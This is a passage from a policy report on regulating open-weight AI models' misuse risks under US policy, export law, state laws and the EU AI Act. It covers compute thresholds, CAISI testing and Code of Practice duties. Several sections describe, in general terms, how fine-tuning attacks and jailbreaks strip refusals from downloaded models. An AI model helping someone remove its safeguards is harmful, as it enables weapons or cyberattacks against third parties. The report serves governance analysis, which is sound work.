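NIST invited comments on the January draft until 15 March 2025. The official notice, reproduced in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), presented the draft as a response to the executive order that Trump revoked on 20 January. The draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force, so the revocation alone did not stop NIST from finishing the work.

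NIST does not appear to have finalized the draft, announced a replacement or formally withdrawn it. A March 2026 note on Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it. The latest known text is therefore the January 2025 draft, which predates GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

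A later document in the same series, NIST AI 800-4, reviews how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST and CAISI were developing guidance on cyber threats to AI systems. Such threats are a different problem from misuse, because a company can protect its own AI from intruders while a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack somebody else.

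### What CAISI can do

The Department of Commerce set out CAISI's current role when it renamed the institute in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified tests for national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. Developers do not need its approval to publish weights.

CAISI's tests often come too late to affect a release. It assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published the weights, and its findings on GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after that model's weights were published. The joint results for Kimi K3 appeared before the promised publication date for the weights, but Moonshot was free to publish regardless of the results.

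The tests can still influence buyers. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. A developer whose model tests poorly could lose government customers. That may matter to an American company, but it gives CAISI little influence over a Chinese developer that does not expect to sell to the US government, and none over someone who has already downloaded the weights.

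If CAISI found before publication that a model could help someone make a weapon, it could warn the developer and other parts of the government. Only the developer or another agency with the legal power to intervene could stop the release.

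## Can the US government restrict a release of weights while promoting open models?

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights, and since July 2025 official policy has left the choice to the developer. The government could still try to use existing powers against a particular release. In June 2026 it used one of these powers against two closed models, but nobody knows whether the same power would work against weights a company was about to publish.

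### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* presents open models as a strategic asset. It says they could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, and calls for leading American open models "founded on American values". According to the plan, whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", but the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

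Most of the proposed support concerns computing power. Startups often have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies, so the plan recommends a financial market where they could buy computing time much as traders buy commodities. It also recommends giving researchers more access to private companies' computers and models. The plan asks NTIA, which had recommended monitoring the risks of open weights a year earlier, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

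The same plan says that the most capable models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gives CAISI the job of working with developers to test their models for these risks. It also recommends that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

Promoting open models is easy to reconcile with DNA screening but harder to reconcile with testing models. The plan gives officials no instructions for a case in which CAISI finds that a model could help someone make a weapon and its developer still wants to publish the weights.

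### A federal review that exempts open weights

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also led to a voluntary framework for government review of such models before release.

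Open-weight models are exempt from the framework, at least for now. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering including these models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal. The administration kept the framework private, so officials have not had to explain the exemption in public. On 9 September, a group of advocates was still asking the president to release the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

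Reviewing open-weight models less strictly than hosted ones is hard to justify on safety grounds. If reviewers miss a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer can add a filter the next day, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. One possible defence is that open-weight models trail closed ones, so officials will usually have seen an ability in a closed model first. They would then know that the ability exists, but not whether a particular set of weights has it.

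Ending the exemption might also change less than it seems, depending on how officials define covered models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes them as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If the standard rises with each new closed model, an open-weight model that is always four months behind will never meet it. If officials instead fix the standard at the models of June 2026, open-weight models could meet it within months.

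The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does not appear to fill the gap. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
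2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

Published accounts of the accord mention no provision on open weights. A developer of open-weight models could follow most of it, because auditors can examine how a company tests a model before release, but nobody can monitor the deployment of private copies. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, signed the accord, while Reflection AI, which makes Beam, did not.

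The accord is also weak for closed models. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

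### What export law covers

Export law gives the government its clearest existing power over model weights. The main rules for civilian technology are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department enforces. A company that wants to send weights abroad has to work through several questions:

1. Has someone already published the technology? If so, the regulations generally do not apply. Technology counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.
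2. If it is still private, does the list of controlled items include it? Items on the list need a licence for some or all destinations.
3. If it is not on the list, has BIS told this particular company that it needs a licence anyway? BIS can do so by letter, without a public rule.
4. Will a foreign person receive it? Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

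For open weights, the first answer is usually enough to decide the question. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues that every open-weight model automatically qualifies as published. That is probably right for most of them, but a model might not qualify if its licence stopped users from sharing the weights.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the list for the first time. Its AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, that threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used. The rule expressly did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have lifted the licence requirement for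 some closed models.

As in NTIA's third comparison, the reasoning was that restricting a closed model achieves little when attackers can download a better open one. The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

Removing the exemption for published weights would not have made the rule a good safeguard against misuse, because the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to hacking ability. A common estimate is:

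training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. To reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, Z.ai would have needed to train it on about 417 trillion tokens, far more than developers usually report. Reinforcement learning adds more operations, but the model probably still falls well below the threshold. An American model of the same design probably would too, even though GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

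### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

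The order stretched the usual meaning of "export". Anthropic's foreign customers sent in text and got text back, but never received the weights. BIS had earlier advised cloud companies that letting foreign customers run software on a remote server does not in itself export the software. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

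The legal argument would be simpler for open weights in one respect, because a person who downloads a model receives the technology itself. Sending the file abroad therefore looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a question does. The exclusion for published technology also does not apply until the developer publishes the weights. BIS could therefore write to an American company that had announced a release and require a licence before any foreign person received the file. No company can publish a file for Americans only, so refusing the licence would in effect block the release.

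The company would have a serious objection, because the regulations generally let people publish unclassified technology without a licence, and the controls no longer apply once it is published. If BIS could require a licence to publish, this exclusion would protect only people whom BIS had chosen not to stop. The company could also invoke the First Amendment, and a court would probably scrutinise an order that stops publication in advance more closely than one that limits a commercial service.

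BIS could strengthen its position by changing the rule. The regulations already make an exception for certain files that a machine can use to produce a gun, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for the weights of models that pass a hacking or biological threshold would give developers notice of what the government considers too dangerous. The new exception would still face a constitutional challenge, and gun files continue to circulate online despite the existing one.

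No court has settled these questions. Anthropic obeyed the June order, and the government lifted it after 18 days. The government might therefore be able to delay a release simply because the company prefers not to sue. This is more likely with a large company that has other business with Washington than with a small group of researchers who could upload the weights within hours.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Officials can send a letter about a hosted model at any time, but a letter about open weights has to arrive before the developer uploads them. Officials would need to know about the release and have test results beforehand. The new review framework could have provided both, but it exempts open-weight models.

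### What the order did to the promotion policy

The June order also gave foreign customers a reason to want weights of their own. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any business could download and run without regard to borders. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

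In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" to leading American ones. Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, said the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy.

Blocking an open release would be less disruptive than the June order in one way, since nobody would lose a model they already used. The main drawback would be uncertainty. A company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model whose business case depends on publication, then receive a letter blocking it a week before release. A published threshold would reduce that risk, so even someone who wants more open models has a reason to prefer a rule to case-by-case orders.

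### California and New York

State law doesn't have separate rules for open developers either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, and report on each new model when they deploy it.

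Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. An open developer above both limits therefore has the same basic duties as a closed one. The one practical allowance is that the duty to describe protections against theft applies to "unreleased" weights, so developers can still publish them later. The law requires disclosure and does not let California forbid a release.

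New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. As legislators first passed it in June 2025, it would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That could have greatly affected developers of open-weight models, who could not have relied on account bans or later updates to make the risk reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

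Both laws probably miss many open-weight models. The threshold of 10^26 operations excludes efficient models such as GLM-5.3, and the revenue limit exempts small companies from most duties. These limits spare startups and universities paperwork, but publishing a small developer's weights is no safer than publishing those of an equally capable model from a large developer.

The state AI laws may not last, because the White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override them without creating a new regulator. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued that this oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026). Public accounts of the bill do not describe a separate rule for open weights.

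Any law restricting the release of weights would need a test for which models are too dangerous to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to OpenAI's proposed federal framework because there are no agreed methods yet for measuring models' cyber and CBRN abilities. Under the proposal, CAISI would develop these methods later with the companies whose models it tests. An unreliable test would do more harm under a ban on publication than under a reporting duty, since it could allow the permanent release of a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

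### The argument over American releases

The public dispute began on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). In August, Microsoft posted a much longer list of signatories that included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but still not Anthropic.

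The signatories admit that "open weights carry real and distinct risks". They oppose "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Their main security argument is that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

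Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports the argument about defenders. The usual reply is that a company can give trusted defenders early access to a closed model without releasing it to everyone. But the company is unlikely to select a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library, though both could use an open model.

A standard of demonstrated harm is harder to defend. Attacks that use private copies of a model are difficult to attribute, so proof might come late or never. Only a restriction imposed before release can work, and requiring proof of harm from open weights would in practice rule that out. The signatories could reply that predictions of disaster have often been wrong, and that a government allowed to act on predictions alone could block almost anything. An intermediate standard, such as requiring evidence from a realistic test that a model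 has a dangerous ability, would address much of both objections.

OpenAI still had doubts after signing. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replied that early tests suggested the threat might not justify the alarm, citing Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench. That reply was reasonable in August, but it is much weaker now because GLM-5.3, the model Brockman was writing about, later produced complete exploits in Anthropic's tests.

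Brockman's position is compatible with the letter, if only because "premature" allows a restriction that comes at the right time, though the signatories do not specify when that would be. His warning does not by itself justify limits on American developers, since the model that prompted it was Chinese. If American companies had to withhold comparable models, attackers could still use GLM-5.3, while American defenders would have fewer alternatives to it. The case for a restriction is much stronger when an American developer is about to publish a model clearly more dangerous than any already available.

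Companies involved in the dispute have commercial interests in it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that open models generate one in every four tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* points out that many organisations running open models have no in-house chips to use instead of Nvidia's. Huang has also said that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Current federal policy is close to that position, with a voluntary review for closed models and, so far, an exemption for open ones.

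## Which duties do open-source models escape under the EU AI Act, and when does the exemption end?

The European Union also treats open models more leniently than closed ones, but it does so in a binding law, the AI Act, and not for the most capable models. A developer who releases an ordinary model as open source can skip some paperwork. The developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk ("systemic-risk model" for short) has the same duties whether the model is open or closed. For misuse, this classification matters much more than the exemption, because none of the duties that open-source developers escape is a duty to prevent misuse.

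### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, and for the models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the amended Act). The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, or practices that Article 5 bans. It also does not cover systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots that must tell users they are talking to a machine.

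An open-source program that directs a model to look for weaknesses in a network would therefore mostly escape the Act. But the exemption makes little difference to the program's developer, because the Act does not list hacking tools as high-risk and would impose few duties on a commercial version either.

General-purpose models come under a different chapter, with its own exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out its interpretation of that chapter. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

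Specialised biological models probably fall outside this chapter, so their developers don't need the open-source exemption. The Commission also places a specialised weather model outside the chapter, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

### What open-source developers can skip

The exemptions for general-purpose models are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). They remove three of the five basic duties:

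| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build the model into their products | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
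| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Does not apply | Applies |

The Act exempts open-source developers from documentation duties because they already publish much of what the documentation would contain. But publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright and data-summary duties still apply.

The exemption still makes work harder for officials concerned about misuse. A developer exempt from the technical documentation doesn't have to keep a record of the model's test results for the AI Office. If the developer is in Beijing, the AI Office also has no representative in the EU to contact. The office can still request information, and Article 53(3) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to cooperate, but it may have very little information to start with.

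The Act applies to foreign developers as well as European ones. The European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once its developer uploads it to a public repository for download. The developer, not the repository, is the "provider", the Act's term for whoever is responsible for the model. A free model also counts as being on the market if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

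### Licences, payment and published information

Many open-weight models do not qualify as open source under the Act. The licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, change it and pass it on. The European Commission lists several terms that would disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or parts of it
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
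- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does not meet the exemption's licence requirement because companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. The Canadian company Cohere's licence for the Command R+ weights does not meet it either, because it allows only non-commercial use. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.3-Flash, meets the requirement.

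The licence for the full GLM-5.3 is a harder case because it requires very large businesses that sell access to the model to undergo a security review. The Commission allows safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, provided they are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups of users. Z.ai could argue that the review is such a term, but it depends on a company's revenue rather than on what the company does with the model, and a smaller host could be just as careless. The licence therefore probably does not qualify for the exemption, which would give Z.ai more duties for GLM-5.3 than for the Flash version.

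The Commission also lets developers verify users before they download a model, as long as the checks do not discriminate by, for example, country of origin. These checks may help prevent misuse, but they cover only people who download the model directly from the developer. The licence must let those users redistribute the model, so others can get a copy from them without being checked.

Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model. The Commission counts indirect charges, such as making commercial users pay while academics use the model free, or offering it only through a website that carries paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts too, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. Developers can sell an optional hosted service alongside free weights without losing the exemption.

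Finally, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The information on use must cover the model's capabilities and limitations and explain how to build it into a product. The Act does not require the training code or a detailed account of the training data, both of which the Open Source Initiative requires. The Act's definition of open source is therefore looser than the Initiative's but stricter than everyday usage, in which any downloadable model is called open source.

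A developer whose model fails these conditions can still publish the weights, but has to carry out all five basic duties.

### How a model becomes a systemic-risk model

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

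The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, and number of registered users. Counting registered users works better for hosted services than for open weights, since people can download and share a model without registering with its developer.

For a model near or above the threshold, the European Commission expects the following procedure:

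1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much computing the whole of training will take.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the developer keeps counting, because later training could take the total over the threshold.
3. The developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, for instance by submitting benchmark results or forecasts. It has to prove its case.
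4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The extra duties apply while it decides, and end if it accepts them. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

If the Commission designates a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start when it informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. For an open-weight model, the duties may start too late to help much, because the weights could already have been public for months.

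Notification before training is much more useful because officials can examine a model while its developer can still change or withhold it. US agencies have no comparable right to advance notice. A developer that fails to notify also risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

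A developer cannot avoid classification by citing a model's safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has the underlying risk, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can often remove the safeguards.

A weaker part of the system is that it compares a model with the "most advanced" ones. The Commission says this is not a fixed level of capability and expects it to rise. A developer could therefore argue that an open-weight model four months behind the leaders is no longer among the most advanced, even if it could do serious damage. This is the same problem as with a moving baseline for marginal risk, although here the developer has to convince the Commission.

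### Three models and the threshold

The formula used earlier for the rescinded US export rule, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, also works here. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to two older models and to GLM-5.3, for which the number of tokens is an assumption:

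| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 8.6 × 10^24 | No, but close |

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama's training took more than 11 times as many operations because it uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The European Commission gives a formula based on total parameters, but only for models like Llama. Using total parameters for DeepSeek-V3 would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put it well above the threshold.

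Llama 3.1 405B therefore presumably has systemic risk, but Meta doesn't have to comply fully yet. According to the European Commission, developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The GLM-5.3 estimate assumes 36 trillion tokens, the amount the Commission reports for two small models in its worked examples. Z.ai would have needed about 42 trillion to reach the threshold through initial training alone. But the Commission also counts later training, including the computing used to generate private synthetic data. If these stages added about 16% to the estimate, GLM-5.3 would cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so two good-faith estimates could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

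The Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, even if the developer gives it a new version number. Z.ai reportedly built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so the computing power it used for both stages of later training should count towards one total.

### Does a compute threshold identify dangerous models?

As with the US export rule, training compute is a poor guide to how much a model could help an attacker. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is above the threshold but much worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, which may be below it. Further training on the same base model made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. That training counts towards the compute total, but every operation counts equally, whatever the model is being trained to do.

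The counting rules also leave out some of the computing behind a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, and the European Commission doesn't require the developer to count the computing used to train the parent. A distilled model could therefore learn skills that took a great deal of computing to develop and still be well below the threshold of 10^25 operations.

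The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but uses it because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. That is a good reason to use a compute threshold as an early warning. The Act also allows the Commission to add benchmarks, but until it does, only compute triggers a developer's duty to notify it. If a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, officials have to notice this themselves and designate it.

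Much of the pressure to change the threshold has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026, tens of models were due to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amended Act still has the original figure.

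Raising the compute threshold would reasonably remove some large, outdated models from the system, but it would also make the Commission more dependent on designation to catch efficient models such as GLM-5.3. The Commission's research arm has studied benchmarks and a model's reach as other ways to identify systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Work on the systemic-risk criteria is more urgent for preventing misuse than work on the threshold. But an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and gave the criteria less priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

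### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the open-source exemptions, the 10^25 threshold or the classification procedure. Their only change to the chapter on general-purpose models was to remove the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Omnibus delayed many rules for high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

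The Omnibus added two bans that include open-source systems and apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break these bans without intending to produce such material if the system foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without significant technical modification and the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

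According to the European Parliament and Council, what a developer must do when people get round its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it is open source. This shows that the EU can write a rule against misuse that covers open-source developers without banning open release. The rule concerns sexual images, the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest added harm from open models.

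A similar rule for weapons or hacking would leave a large gap if it kept the wording about significant technical modification. Developers would have to prevent misuse of the system as they released it, but perhaps not misuse by someone who had retrained the model to remove its refusals, which an attacker who wants help with a pathogen has good reason to do.

### When someone else modifies the model

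The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, it compares the computing used for the modification with that used for the original training:

modification operations > original training operations ÷ 3

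For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold of one-third of the original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the model on another 4.9 trillion tokens. The longest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used about 305 million tokens to try to teach a model dangerous biology. The same attack on DeepSeek-V3 would use about 1/16,000 of the threshold compute. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less training.

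If the person modifying the model cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

The Commission uses a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It also assumes that changing a model substantially takes a lot of training. That is often true of adding a broad new ability, but removing safeguards is much easier. A fine-tune can therefore make a model far more dangerous with negligible compute.

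According to a European Commission summary of the guidelines, a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. A compute threshold low enough to cover people who remove a model's refusals would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to its own records. A test based on how a modification affects the model's safeguards could distinguish between the two.

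The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk enough to make the person who removed them a provider. But that argument would work only in some cases. A hobbyist who gives away an "uncensored" version may not be engaged in commercial activity, and an attacker who keeps the altered model private has not placed it on the market.

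In most cases, responsibility stays with the original developer. The Commission makes those who modify a model very heavily responsible for their changes, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This implies that the original developer can foresee small, common changes, such as the removal of refusals, and should plan for them. But only developers of systemic-risk models have a duty to assess such risks. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold and the Commission has not designated it, and someone strips its safeguards, the Act usually requires neither that person nor the original developer to assess the danger.

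## What must the provider of an open model with systemic risk do about misuse?

The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess how people could misuse it, including people who strip its safeguards. RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant provision, makes no exception for open models. The developer has four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.
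2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Protect the model, and the equipment it runs on, against intruders.

The Act's recitals, which explain its aims and help courts interpret it, mention weapons and hacking, although Article 55 does not. Recital 110 gives two examples of systemic risk from misuse: a model could make it easier to develop or use CBRN weapons, or it could help people find and exploit software flaws. It also lists factors that affect the risk, including how a developer releases a model and how likely users are to remove its safeguards.

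According to Recital 112, developers should notify the Commission early, especially if they plan to release a model as open source, because the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out after release. The recital does not explain what developers should do if a duty has become impossible to perform.

### The Code of Practice

The details are in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Under Article 55(2), developers who do not follow an approved code or a European standard must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive proof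 of compliance.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer of open-weight models was on the list. They must still comply with Article 55 if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market, but they have not promised to do so in the way the Code describes.

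### Identifying and testing for misuse

Signatories must examine four risks for every systemic-risk model. Two of them, CBRN attacks and large-scale cyberattacks, directly concern misuse, and the others are loss of control and harmful manipulation. For the first two, signatories consider whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they could do. Signatories write scenarios of how the harm could happen, then estimate its probability and severity.

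The testing rules suit open-weight models well. Testers must draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in the developer's scenarios could, fine-tuning the model if necessary. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a realistic scenario has to include an attacker who removes its refusals and trains it further. OpenAI did roughly this in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

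Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it searches early and cannot find qualified ones, or the model qualifies for an easier path described below. The developer can do all of this before publishing the weights, so open release does not prevent compliance at this stage.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

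Each signatory sets its own limits. For CBRN and cyber risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and justify why a model in a given tier is acceptable. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It can add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict or withhold the release, or withdraw a model already released. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, to ensure that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds.

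This forward-looking condition is much harder to meet for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer cannot add a filter later if its forecast proves wrong. Withdrawal and recall are still listed as possible measures, but they cannot remove private copies.

Signatories do not need the AI Office's approval for the decision, but they send it a report with their test results and their reasons for going ahead by the time they place the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with its reasons without delay. The extra time is a minor concession for a hosted model, but if the weights are published, officials might not see the detailed test results until people all over the world have downloaded the model.

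### Safeguards that must withstand fine-tuning

The passage on safeguards matters most for open developers. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and the developer must take its "release and distribution strategy" into account.

The second phrase, on taking the release strategy into account, should mean demanding more of the safeguards inside an open model, because publishing the weights gives every attacker the chance to fine-tune it. An open developer might read the phrase as a concession, since nobody can expect it to run filters on other people's computers. That reading is hard to defend because Samwald and colleagues ask for the whole chapter to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

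The Code gives examples of safeguards, most of which lose their force after publication:

| Example in the Code | On a private copy |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Still works, at least partly |
| Monitoring and filtering requests and answers | Absent unless the user chooses to run it |
| Training the model to refuse | Usually easy to remove |
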